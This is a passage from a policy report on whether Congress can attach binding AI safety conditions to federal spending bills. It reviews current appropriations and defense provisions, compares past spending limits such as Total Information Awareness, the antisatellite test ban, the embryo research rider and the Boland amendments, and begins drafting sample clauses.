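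Clause 2 of House rule XXI bars provisions in a general appropriations bill that change existing law. Any member can enforce it by raising a point of order, an objection that, if the chair agrees, removes the provision from the bill or blocks an amendment containing it. House precedents allow limitations, which refuse money for a purpose, on the reasoning that Congress need not fund everything the law permits. A limitation must apply only to the funds in the bill and give officials no new duties. The rule also forbids making money depend on information that existing law does not require.

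Most safety conditions would break this rule. A simple ban on spending money to connect AI models to a particular reactor might qualify as a limitation. A ban that lasted until the department reported safety test results would not, unless another law already required the tests.

The House often waives clause 2 for text its Appropriations Committee has written. In June 2026, the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, proposed waiving clause 2 for everything already in H.R. 9022 and allowing only the amendments it had selected. The House tabled the proposal on July 13, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 9022* (2026).

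The committee left out an amendment from Representative Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, that closely resembles what supporters of AI safety conditions might propose. It would have withheld money for a 2025 executive order on advanced reactors unless the Energy Secretary sent Congress a report covering safety, siting and emergency protocols. The committee also left out a proposal by Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia for a report on unauthorized AI tools in the department's computer systems.

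The committee did accept many amendments that add a sum to an account and subtract the same sum. These leave the account's funding unchanged, but they give the sponsor debate time and a way to put a request on the record. One from Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana would add and subtract $10 million to direct the Secretary to report on nuclear materials testing within 240 days. An AI safety amendment in this form would have a better chance of a vote than Titus's, but it would have no legal force. Supporters of a binding condition are therefore much better off getting it into the committee's own draft.

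### Riders compared with authorization acts

A rider is usually faster than a standalone bill. The bill to write the Genesis Mission into law has stalled in committee, while Congress must pass some kind of spending law every year. Supporters who fail with a rider can try again within months. But they must also defend a successful rider every year.

Authorization acts allow more detail than appropriations acts. Sections 303, 304 and 305 are one sentence each, and rule XXI discourages anything longer. An authorization act can define a dangerous capability, name the tester, protect confidential results and specify what happens after a failed test. The members who write it are also likely to know the subject better. The House Science Committee has held hearings on the Mission and drafted the CAISI bill, while the Energy and Water subcommittee covers dams, nuclear weapons and regional development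 in a single bill.

A rider's main advantage is that Congress can attach it to a bill that must pass. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that Senate Republicans were warming to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran and provide new money for the Pentagon. The proposal could pass with the next stopgap funding bill. On its own, the Iran restriction would probably face a veto.

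This leverage has limits. It was unclear whether President Trump and House Republicans would accept the Iran restriction, and negotiators short of time often drop contested riders. The executive branch can use the deadline too. According to Trapnell, the White House sent Congress its own list of requests for the stopgap, including money for its Golden Dome missile defense program. An AI safety condition would be a minor item in such a negotiation, which could help it pass without opposition or make it easy to drop.

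Some authorization acts have the same advantage. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on December 3 that the annual defense authorization act could pass if it had a bill "to ride on". Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than six decades, so supporters of AI conditions can use that act to set detailed rules for military AI and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department's civilian science programs have no equivalent annual act, so the Energy and Water bill is the main annual chance to set terms for most of the Genesis Mission. Democrats will control the House from January, including the committee that drafts the House version of that bill.

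## What has Congress already required of federal AI programs?

Congress has put very few binding safety conditions on federal AI programs. Such a condition stops an agency from spending money or going ahead with a program until it meets the requirement. Most of the AI provisions Congress has enacted instead provide research money, require reports or encourage agencies to use AI more. Reporting requirements make officials inform Congress but don't restrict the program. Money for safety work pays for testing or standards without requiring anyone to act on the results. Agencies can legally ignore provisions that only encourage them to use AI more.

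### The fiscal 2026 spending acts

H.R. 6938, now Public Law 119-74, combines the fiscal 2026 spending bills for the Energy Department, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and environmental agencies. The House passed it 397 to 28 on January 8, 2026, and the Senate 82 to 15 a week later, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Its terms still apply under the current stopgap funding law.

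This package supports AI safety work most clearly through its funding for NIST, which houses CAISI. The explanatory statement directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement. It also provides "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, including standards and testing.

The $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend much less than that on CAISI and still follow the direction. A group of House members asked the appropriators in April for full funding of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027. Their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center, which makes the commitment sound firmer than it is.

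Neither figure appears in the paragraph of the act that funds NIST's research. That paragraph of H.R. 6938, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST $1,249,239,000 for research and services without mentioning AI or CAISI. Section 4 gives the explanatory statement the same effect as a House-Senate conference committee's statement, but this does not make each of its directions law.

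The same paragraph contains a model for making the AI money binding. It requires NIST to spend $405,331,366 on members' local projects, in the amounts listed in the statement's table, and bars the agency from transferring that money to any other purpose. It also limits NIST's spending on official receptions to $5,000. Congress could have added a similar clause for AI testing, which NIST is strongly expected but not legally required to fund.

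The package also sets management rules for the agencies funded in the same bill as CAISI. Federal Budget IQ reports that these agencies must send the appropriations committees a spending plan within 45 days of enactment and give 45 days' notice of layoffs. They also need the committees' approval to cut or reprogram any program listed in the statement. This approval rule is a committee veto, so it probably depends on the agencies' cooperation.

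These rules could still help a center as small as CAISI, because members of Congress would have a chance to object before the Commerce Department dismissed its staff or moved its money. But the rules protect only the center's budget. They do not specify which models CAISI must test or impose consequences on developers whose models do badly.

The statement sets aside $30 million of the National Science Foundation's $8.75 billion for the National AI Research Resource pilot. This money mainly supports wider access to AI, though some of the academics who use the pilot may study safety. Congress also told the foundation to distribute its research money equitably among its directorates, which limits how far it can favor AI over other fields.

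The Energy Department's Office of Science received $8.4 billion, $160 million more than the year before. According to the House Appropriations Committee's summary, the act maintains support for high-performance computing, quantum computing and AI. That statement encourages the work but does not require any testing.

Negotiators won broad support for the package partly by dropping contested policy provisions. Representative Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, told the House that her side had removed 76 partisan riders. An AI safety condition would have had a better chance in these talks if members of both parties had asked for it.

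No member tried to add an AI safety condition at the last stage. The House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026) lists 40 submitted amendments, and none concerned AI. One was an earlier version of Representative Titus's reactor safety amendment. The House considered the package under a closed rule, which allows no floor amendments, and approved that rule 214 to 212. Supporters of an AI safety condition would have needed to persuade the subcommittee negotiators weeks earlier, while they were drafting the compromise.

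### The Energy Department's fiscal 2027 money

The administration's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office gave Congress an opportunity to set terms. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* lists the office among three newly established under Gil, but both chambers declined the request.

The House Appropriations Committee's bill, H.R. 9022, is nevertheless friendly to AI. It would give the Energy Department $50.4 billion, up from $49.1 billion in fiscal 2026 but below the $54.5 billion requested, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) reported that the bill would move money away from renewable energy programs and spend more on AI. It described a department more focused on nuclear weapons, AI and computing than ever before.

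The House Appropriations Committee says in its summary that the bill's $8.525 billion for the Office of Science includes more support for AI, "including the Trump Administration's Genesis Mission". The fiscal 2026 summary did not mention the Mission in its line on AI. However, the bill's text gives Genesis no separate budget line and attaches no safety duty to the increase. The committee directs that Mission projects stay within their programs' original purpose, which protects other research from losing money to AI but would do little to make the AI work safer.

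As the bill headed for the House floor, members filed amendments on other AI concerns, namely data centers and energy affordability, according to *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* (Picon, 2026). The House tabled the debate rule before voting on any of them.

The Senate took much longer to produce a bill, with the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) publishing its Energy and Water draft on November 12, less than a month before the stopgap expires. Wilkinson reports that the draft recommends capping Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices at roughly $467.8 million. That is about 39 percent of what the administration wanted for the AI and quantum office, although the two figures may not cover the same activities.

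The ceiling is in the explanatory statement accompanying the draft, so it would bind the department only if Congress also wrote it into the act. Even then, it would limit only how much the department spends on the Mission, and the department could still train and release any model it could afford.

A ceiling would indirectly help safety oversight. To show it was within the limit, the department would have to decide which projects count as Genesis work and track their costs. Congress could then use the same list to define which projects must meet a safety condition. At present, a drafter would have to write that definition from scratch.

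The House and Senate must still reconcile their positions. The House would increase AI support without stating a figure for Genesis, while the Senate draft has a figure and a limit. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, warned that both the funding levels and the protective language remained unsettled. The group worries mainly that the administration will delay or redirect research money. The protective language would also matter to any money that Congress set aside for AI testing.

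### CAISI and the science agencies in fiscal 2027

The chambers are further apart on the bill that funds CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The House version provides $725 million for NIST's research, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million, or about 14 percent, less than in fiscal 2026. The members who wrote in April had asked for an increase.

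A smaller total need not mean a cut for CAISI, because appropriators can still direct a set amount to it. But the current direction sets only a maximum, and NIST would have more reason to spend less on the center if its other laboratories were losing funding. A minimum for CAISI in the text of the act would protect it much better.

The House would also cut the National Science Foundation to $7.0 billion, about 20 percent below its current level. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, notes in its *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) that the President had asked for a cut of nearly 55 percent. He also proposed eliminating the foundation's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. The House bill takes no position on that proposal, which leaves the agency more room to decide.

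McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate draft would instead raise the foundation's budget modestly. The Senate Appropriations Committee gives its reasons in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which encourages more AI research at the foundation, NIST and the federal weather and ocean agency, alongside quantum science and weather research, to strengthen American competitiveness.

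The draft is much stricter about costs. It would continue to require agencies to notify the committee immediately when they identify a program overrunning its cost by more than 10 percent. GAO would continue to review the largest NASA and National Science Foundation projects and report twice a year. Neither rule concerns AI, but agencies already know how to comply with the overrun rule, and Congress could adapt it to require immediate notice when an agency discovers that a federally funded model has a dangerous capability or has acted outside its permitted limits.

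Several pending bills would give AI testing a firmer legal basis. The House Science Committee's CAISI bill, which Roll Call covered in June, would authorize twice the center's current maximum funding but let appropriators set the actual amount. In February, Young, Cantwell and colleagues (2026) introduced S. 3952 to establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools. Its four named sponsors are two Republicans and two Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

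Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a broader proposal. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and includes a section on CAISI. It is a discussion draft, so it is open for comment and its sponsors can change any part of it before they introduce a bill. Supporters of all these proposals will probably have to start again in 2027.

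### Military AI and the defense authorization acts

Congress has enacted more AI-specific duties for the Defense Department than for any civilian agency, largely because the annual defense authorization act gives the armed services committees a regular chance to write lasting rules.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, made it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons requires positive human action. As a statement of policy, the provision guides officials and gives members of Congress a standard to cite at hearings, but it does not withhold money from a nuclear command system that departs from that standard.

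The same act requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon can meet this requirement by reporting accurately on a weapon that members consider unsafe. Congress would then know about the weapon but would have to pass another law to stop it.

The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, contains the most developed oversight provisions. It requires the department to set up a team to create a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. This is the closest any enacted provision comes to a general testing requirement for federal AI. Its weakness is that a poor assessment does not automatically end a program or cut off its money. The officials who receive the result decide what to do, and they may be the same officials who wanted the system.

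The act also created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior defense officials. It must study how the most advanced AI may develop, including systems that match or exceed human abilities, and propose policies for adopting and controlling it. The committee must report to Congress but cannot block a purchase.

Two other provisions of the fiscal 2026 act, both about security, have more force. One directs the department to write cybersecurity and physical security requirements for companies that supply it with AI, covering threats such as model theft and tampering, and to include them in its contracting rules. A contractor that accepts those terms can lose work for breaking them. The other requires the department to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers off its systems, subject to waivers. This ban depends on who made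 the model, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

Appropriators have so far concentrated on weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five fiscal 2027 bills, including Defense, on November 16. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of that bill, describes nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Its opening list of priorities includes munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding, but not AI.

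Despite that omission, the bill may still provide substantial funding for AI, since modern drones and missile defenses often depend on it. For example, the bill includes an additional $170 million to develop and integrate air and missile defense software. A safety condition that applied only to budget lines with "artificial intelligence" in their names would probably miss much of the military's use of AI. Drafters would do better to define the systems by what they do, such as choosing targets or controlling a weapon.

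The fiscal 2027 defense authorization (S. 4784 in the Senate) was still unfinished in early December. It remains the bill most likely to carry new AI requirements before the current Congress ends. If it fails, the oversight provisions of the fiscal 2025 and 2026 defense authorization acts would generally stay in effect.

### How many provisions would stop the money?

The table sorts the main provisions by their effect on an agency or contractor that falls short.

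| Provision | Status | Type | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement | Fiscal 2026 explanatory statement | Money, partly for safety work | Objections from the committees |
| Up to $10 million for CAISI | Fiscal 2026 explanatory statement | Money for safety work | None, because NIST may spend less |
| $30 million for the National AI Research Resource pilot | Fiscal 2026 explanatory statement | Encouragement to use AI | Objections from the committees |
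| Support for AI at the Office of Science | Summary of the fiscal 2026 act | Encouragement to use AI | None |
| Ceiling of about $467.8 million on Genesis-related work | Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Budget control | Depends on the wording of the final act |
| $20 million a year for CAISI | Pending House bill | Authorization of money for safety work | None until Congress enacts the bill |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Enacted, fiscal 2025 defense act | Statement of policy | Political criticism |
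| Reports on autonomous weapons | Enacted, fiscal 2025 defense act | Reporting duty | No automatic loss of money |
| Framework for assessing military AI models | Enacted, fiscal 2026 defense act | Duty to test | No automatic loss of money |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Enacted, fiscal 2026 defense act | Reporting duty | No automatic loss of money |
| Security requirements for AI contractors | Enacted, fiscal 2026 defense act | Binding security condition | Possible loss of the contract |
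| Exclusion of DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI | Enacted, fiscal 2026 defense act | Binding security condition | The department must remove the AI or obtain a waiver |

None of these 12 provisions would stop funding because an AI model failed a safety test. The two binding conditions concern a contractor's security and a developer's identity. The provisions that fund or require testing do not require any particular response to a bad result.

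The Senate draft of the bill that funds CAISI continues an existing rule that bars agencies from paying award or incentive fees to contractors whose performance is below satisfactory. An official's written evaluation is enough for a contractor to lose the fee, though the contractor keeps the contract. An equivalent rule for AI would need a test, a passing standard and someone with authority to apply it. CAISI and the Pentagon's assessment team could supply the test, but Congress has not yet enacted a standard or a consequence for failing to meet it.

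## Have spending limits controlled contested technology programs before?

Congress has restrained other disputed programs more firmly than it has restrained federal AI. In the 1980s it stopped the Air Force from testing an anti-satellite weapon. In 2003 it ended a Pentagon data-mining program, although some of the software moved to other agencies for intelligence work. Since 1996 it has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but government lawyers read the ban narrowly enough to allow funding for work on embryonic stem cells. When Congress cut off aid to the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, White House officials raised money elsewhere.

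The contra case concerned a covert war, not a technology program, but it is the best-known example of officials evading a spending limit. Four chosen cases cannot show how often spending limits succeed, but they are useful for seeing how officials respond to particular wording.

### Total Information Awareness

After the September 11 attacks, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most experimental work, began a project called Total Information Awareness. It aimed to find terrorists by sifting through data that, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office, included citizens' financial transactions, travel and medical records. The project and related programs had $137.5 million in fiscal 2003, and the Pentagon requested $169.2 million for fiscal 2004.

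In January 2003, Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered an amendment to an overdue spending bill. The text in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003) would have cut off research money for the program at the Defense Department and every other agency 60 days after enactment. Government Technology reported that the Pentagon could avoid the cutoff by sending Congress a report on its procedures and privacy protections, or the President could avoid it by certifying that stopping the program would endanger national security. The amendment also barred agencies from deploying the technology without clear approval from Congress.

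The Senate adopted the amendment unanimously, and the version that became law in February allowed 90 days for the report. In May, Wyden announced in the Senate that he would object to any bill "undoing or modifying" the provision (Wyden, *Intelligence Authorization*, 2003).

DARPA delivered its report on May 20, the day it was due, and the research continued under a new program name, Terrorism Information Awareness. A month later Wyden was still "deeply concerned" about the program, according to *Wyden Questions Pentagon's TIA Report* (Mark, 2003). But the research money had depended only on Congress receiving a report, so members who disliked the answers needed another law.

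Congress cut off funding for the Terrorism Information Awareness program in the fiscal 2004 defense appropriations act. In July, the House version of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), restricted only deployment, while the Senate wanted to end the research as well. Then members learned that the office running the program was also spending millions of dollars on a website for betting on terrorist attacks. Senator Ron Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) that this gave him another reason to keep pressing. In September, the two chambers settled on the Senate's position.

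The final text appears in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Section 8131 bars agencies from committing money from "this or any other Act" to the program. The definition covers the program under both of its names, "any successor program" and the individual components DARPA developed, whichever agency pays for them. The Pentagon therefore could not save the program by renaming it or moving it to another account. The accompanying statement directed the Pentagon to close the DARPA office immediately and let only four of its research projects continue, including software for translating foreign languages.

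In the same section, Congress exempted from the ban "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism intelligence about foreigners. It described these tools in a classified annex and funded them through the intelligence budget. Agencies could use them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-U.S. citizens. Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* reported that negotiators had moved some of the program's software to other agencies for this purpose. Comparable data-mining research elsewhere in the government also continued, according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003).

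The spending limit closed an office and ended a public program within eight months after Wyden's first amendment took effect. The government remained interested in the technology, and because the annex was secret, outsiders could not tell how much of the original work remained. Even Congress had less assurance than the text suggests. In a signing statement printed in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2003), President George W. Bush described advance notice to Congress under two other sections of the act as "a matter of comity" and reserved the right to act without it, especially in wartime.

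### The ban on antisatellite tests

President Reagan decided in 1982 that the United States should build an antisatellite weapon. The Air Force designed a small missile, launched from an F-15 fighter, that would destroy a satellite by hitting it. Opponents in Congress feared an arms race in space. They also argued that American forces depended more on satellites than Soviet forces did and so had more to lose, as Hunter (1995) explains in *A United States Antisatellite Policy for a Multipolar World*. The Soviet Union had its own antisatellite weapon but had stopped testing it in 1982 and declared a moratorium.

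Congress began with conditions that the administration could meet by itself. One compromise banned tests of anti-satellite weapons until March 1, 1985, and then allowed up to three (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Before testing against an object in space, the President also had to certify that the United States was "endeavoring in good faith" to negotiate limits on such weapons. Reagan sent the certification on August 20, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). On September 13, the Air Force destroyed an aging research satellite.

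Three months later Congress adopted a much stronger condition in section 8097 of *Public Law 99-190 Joint Resolution* (1985). It barred the use of money from "this Act or any other Act" to test the weapon "against an object in space" unless the President certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test after October 3, 1985. The President could no longer meet the condition by describing his own intentions. The law was a continuing resolution, but it contained the entire defense appropriation for the year, so it had room for new policy that a short stopgap normally lacks.

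The Air Force looked for work that the spending limit still allowed. It had planned at least two tests in 1986 against balloons in orbit. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported* described a substitute, in which the missile's guidance system would lock on to the heat of stars. The Air Force had tried this in November 1984 and judged the result only a partial success, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can*. A star test could show how flight through the atmosphere affected the missile's sensors, but not whether the missile would hit a satellite.

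This workaround was limited, and the Air Force did not hide it. By May 1987 the United States had conducted only one test against a target in space. In *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), the White House complained that Congress had blocked realistic testing for two years, and asked members to let the ban lapse so that the Air Force could hold three tests in 1988.

Congress renewed the ban in November 1986 through the annual defense authorization act, this time as a direct order to the Secretary of Defense that did not mention money. That version was due to expire on October 1, 1987, and Congress continued the ban for another year. Congress also sharply cut the money for buying the weapon in fiscal 1986 and refused it altogether in fiscal 1987 and 1988.

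In February 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci canceled the program and cited the test bans as a reason, though they were probably not the only one. Reagan had acknowledged cost and technical problems in 1986, although he blamed Congress for many of the program's difficulties (Reagan Library, 1986). Congress's refusal to fund procurement would also have stopped deployment even if the tests had gone well. The ban's direct effect on testing is easier to establish, because the Air Force held no tests against objects in space while Congress forbade them.

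The testing ban did not last much longer than the program. Later in 1988, the House voted 205 to 197 against making the ban permanent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*. The Pentagon started a new antisatellite program involving all three services, partly to win wider support. Supporters of the ban had to win a majority for it every year, and after nearly three years they lost by eight votes.

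### The ban on embryo research

Congress has renewed the Dickey-Wicker amendment every year since 1996. This rider to the annual health spending act bars the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from funding the creation of human embryos for research or "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed". According to the court in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (D.C. Circuit, 2011), Congress adopted it mainly to stop President Clinton from following an NIH report that recommended funding research on embryos from in vitro fertilization.

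Two years later, in 1998, researchers at the University of Wisconsin produced the first stable line of human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into nearly any type of cell in the body. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo, but the line then multiplies indefinitely, so other laboratories can use it for years without destroying another embryo. The rider's drafters had not had to consider whether it covered research on existing lines.

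In January 1999 the health department's general counsel concluded that the rider banning federal funds for embryo research did not cover stem-cell research, because stem cells are not embryos. NIH could therefore fund research on existing cell lines as long as someone else had paid to create them. Clinton left office before NIH funded any projects. President George W. Bush limited funding to about 60 lines that already existed in August 2001, and President Obama lifted that limit in 2009. The rider's text stayed essentially the same, so each president decided how much stem-cell research it would allow.

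James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, sued in August 2009. The appeals court let them proceed because they competed with embryonic stem-cell researchers for NIH grants. In 2010 a district judge stopped the funding, ruling that the rider clearly covered the research. According to Courthouse News, the government said the order would force NIH to shut down eight projects worth $9.5 million and put at risk $64 million already invested in 24 projects. The appeals court suspended the order within weeks and overturned it 2–1 in April 2011.

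The two sides disagreed about the meaning of "research". The scientists argued that a project using stem cells includes the earlier step of extracting them, so it is research in which an embryo is destroyed. The government pointed out that Congress had written "are destroyed", not "were destroyed". Judge Douglas Ginsburg found the present tense persuasive, and added that "research" could mean either one project or a long process. Since the text was ambiguous, he applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the words to cover past destruction as well.

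The rider also forbids putting embryos at risk, and the scientists then argued that federal funding does so by increasing demand for new cell lines. The D.C. Circuit answered in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012) that Congress had not banned research that gives someone an incentive to harm embryos. Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet?* (2012) described a revival of the challenge as very unlikely, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

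Congress could have reversed the narrow reading at any time by adding a few words to the rider, but it kept renewing the text unchanged. NIH argued that Congress had therefore accepted the distinction, since it knew that the department funded stem-cell research. Both chambers kept the rider in their health spending bills for fiscal 2026, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (ERLC, 2025), a guide from the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm.

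The rider has still had an effect. NIH accepted in its 2009 guidelines that it may not fund the extraction of stem cells from embryos, and the court said that NIH would have to reject a grant application that included this step. But the rider blocks funding only for that step, while many of its supporters wanted to keep federal money out of the whole field. An agency might find the same outcome harder to defend today, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 and judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. The argument about the present tense, however, does not depend on deference.

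### The Boland amendments

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began supporting the contras in late 1981. In December 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 for a limit proposed by Representative Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The limit became law that month and barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua".

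The administration said it was aiding the contras to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The contras wanted to overthrow Nicaragua's government, but the limit concerned the American purpose, so the aid continued. Congress then capped the aid at $24 million for fiscal 1984. That spring members learned that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbors, and in October 1984 they cut off military aid completely. The new law barred direct and indirect support by the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities".

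Reagan's National Security Council staff then took over. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and Oliver North, a Marine officer on his staff, helped arrange money from abroad, including about $32 million from Saudi Arabia. Private American donors also contributed, and North used part of the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. A government lawyer advised in 1985 that the ban did not cover the council's staff, because the council was not an agency involved in intelligence activities.

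The operation collapsed in late 1986. Nicaraguan forces shot down a supply plane in October and captured an American crew member, and in November the attorney general announced that money from the Iranian sales had gone to the contras. By then Congress had changed its mind again and approved $100 million in aid.

The Boland amendments carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied mostly on other charges, such as lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and of John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor. Poindexter later ran the DARPA office behind Total Information Awareness, and his record gave members of Congress reason to distrust assurances about the program's privacy protections.

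The cutoff removed the CIA's regular budget as a source of military aid, and officials would not have needed Saudi money if they could have ignored the law. But it did not end American support for the war, and Congress did not find out about the replacement money for about two years.

### Why the results differed

| | Total Information Awareness | Antisatellite tests | Embryo research | Contra aid |
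|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Could outsiders observe a breach?** | At DARPA, yes; in intelligence agencies, rarely | Yes | Usually, through grant records | No, because the operation was secret |
| **How precise was the wording?** | High: named program, successors and components | High: one physical act | Mixed: "research" had two meanings | Low at first, then broad but unclear about White House staff |
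| **Was other money available?** | Yes, in the intelligence budget | Not for the banned tests | Yes, from non-federal sources | Yes, from foreign governments, donors and arms sales |
| **Did Congress exempt classified work?** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Did Congress stay interested?** | Strongly through September 2003 | For nearly three years | Yes, but it never revised the text to cover stem cells | It changed the terms repeatedly |
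| **What happened?** | Program ended, some tools survived | Tests stopped | Ban held for one step of the work | Officials evaded the ban |

The antisatellite ban did best on the first two measures. It is clear whether a missile has hit an object in orbit, and the United States could hardly have destroyed a satellite without other countries noticing. A few events in AI work are similar, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) or connecting a model to a particular laboratory machine. Training a model inside a secure computing center is much harder for outsiders to see, so a condition on training would need records or inspectors to reveal a breach.

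The embryo rider fell short because it relied on a general word in a field that changed. NIH never hid what it was funding, so easier monitoring would not have helped. A ban on using federal money to train a dangerous AI model might leave a laboratory free to adapt or run one that a company had trained with its own money, much as NIH funded research on cells that others had extracted. Unlike the nuclear facility condition in H.R. 9022, an AI condition would need its own definitions, and Congress would have to revisit them when the technology changed. The stem-cell case shows that renewing old wording every year can even strengthen a narrow reading of it.

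Section 8131 has the most useful wording for AI programs. Its references to successors and components guard against officials evading a ban by renaming or dividing a program, which is easy to do with AI. The section also shows that a classified exception can preserve part of what Congress has just banned. Defense and intelligence agencies use AI too, so negotiators of a spending condition on AI would probably face pressure for a similar exception. To limit the damage, they could confine the exception to stated uses, as Congress did in 2003, and require inspectors with security clearances to check those uses.

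Outside money mattered most in the contra case, where the officials involved were willing to deceive Congress. Few AI managers would go that far, but an AI program can have lawful outside support from the start. The Genesis Mission already relies on companies that have pledged computing and model access, so a limit on federal spending may slow a project without stopping it. The antisatellite program had no outside alternative for the forbidden tests because only the Air Force had the missile and the aircraft.

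Sustained attention helped in all four cases, but it could not make up for weak wording. Wyden was able to replace a reporting requirement with a ban because he was still pursuing the program after the report arrived. The majority behind the antisatellite restrictions lasted until the program ended. In four years, Congress went from a vague limit on contra funding to a ceiling, then a ban, then new funding. These changes encouraged officials to believe they only had to keep the rebels supplied until members relented.

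Officials in the four cases complied on paper, read the limit narrowly or acted in secret. None of the administrations involved openly spent forbidden money on the ground that the limit was unconstitutional, as the White House science office did after Congress restricted its contacts with China in 2011. Drafters of an AI condition should expect those three responses first, and only acting in secret requires anyone to break the law.

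The four cases offer less guidance on the kind of condition AI safety advocates usually want, which would release money only after a system passes a test. The antisatellite ban depended on a Soviet action, and the embryo rider forbids an activity outright. Wyden's first provision came closest because it tied research money to evidence about the program's risks. The Pentagon met that condition with a document that did not satisfy him, and the money continued until Congress passed a second law.

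## How would a safety condition on a frontier AI program be written?

The nuclear facility provision in H.R. 9022 is a good starting point because it withholds construction money unless a named office oversees the project. An AI version would bar the Energy Department from spending money to train or deploy a frontier model unless a named evaluator had certified the model. Unlike the nuclear provision, the AI version would have to define most of its own terms.

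Members who wanted to avoid that work could enact a general instruction instead:

> The Secretary shall ensure appropriate safeguards for artificial intelligence systems that receive funds under this Act.

The Secretary could comply with such a clause by signing a memo, but legislators do write them. The New York State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators replaced the text within four months.

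A stronger condition needs several clauses. The clauses quoted under the headings below are illustrations, not text from any bill. Most would need a waiver of the House rule against legislating in a spending bill. Their length is less of a problem, since Section 308 of H.R. 9022, on awards to entities the government considers security risks, has six subsections and lets the Secretary demand documents from applicants.

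### Which money the condition covers

The Genesis Mission draws on annual appropriations, research funds that the laboratories direct themselves, and the 2025 reconciliation act. According to IFP, that act gave $115 million to the department's nuclear weapons agency and also funded civilian AI work. If an AI condition were as narrow as the nuclear facility provision, the department could still pay for a training run with the reconciliation money or unspent funds from earlier years.

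Section 301(h) of the bill would make such a switch hard to detect. It lets the department merge unspent balances with new appropriations and account for them as one fund, so an auditor might not be able to tell which year's dollars paid for a model. The sample clause covers both, borrowing words that the bill already uses to protect overhead rates:

> No official or contractor may use funds made available to the Department of Energy in this or prior Acts, or otherwise made available to the Department, including laboratory overhead, to train or deploy a covered model unless the evaluator has certified that step in advance in writing.

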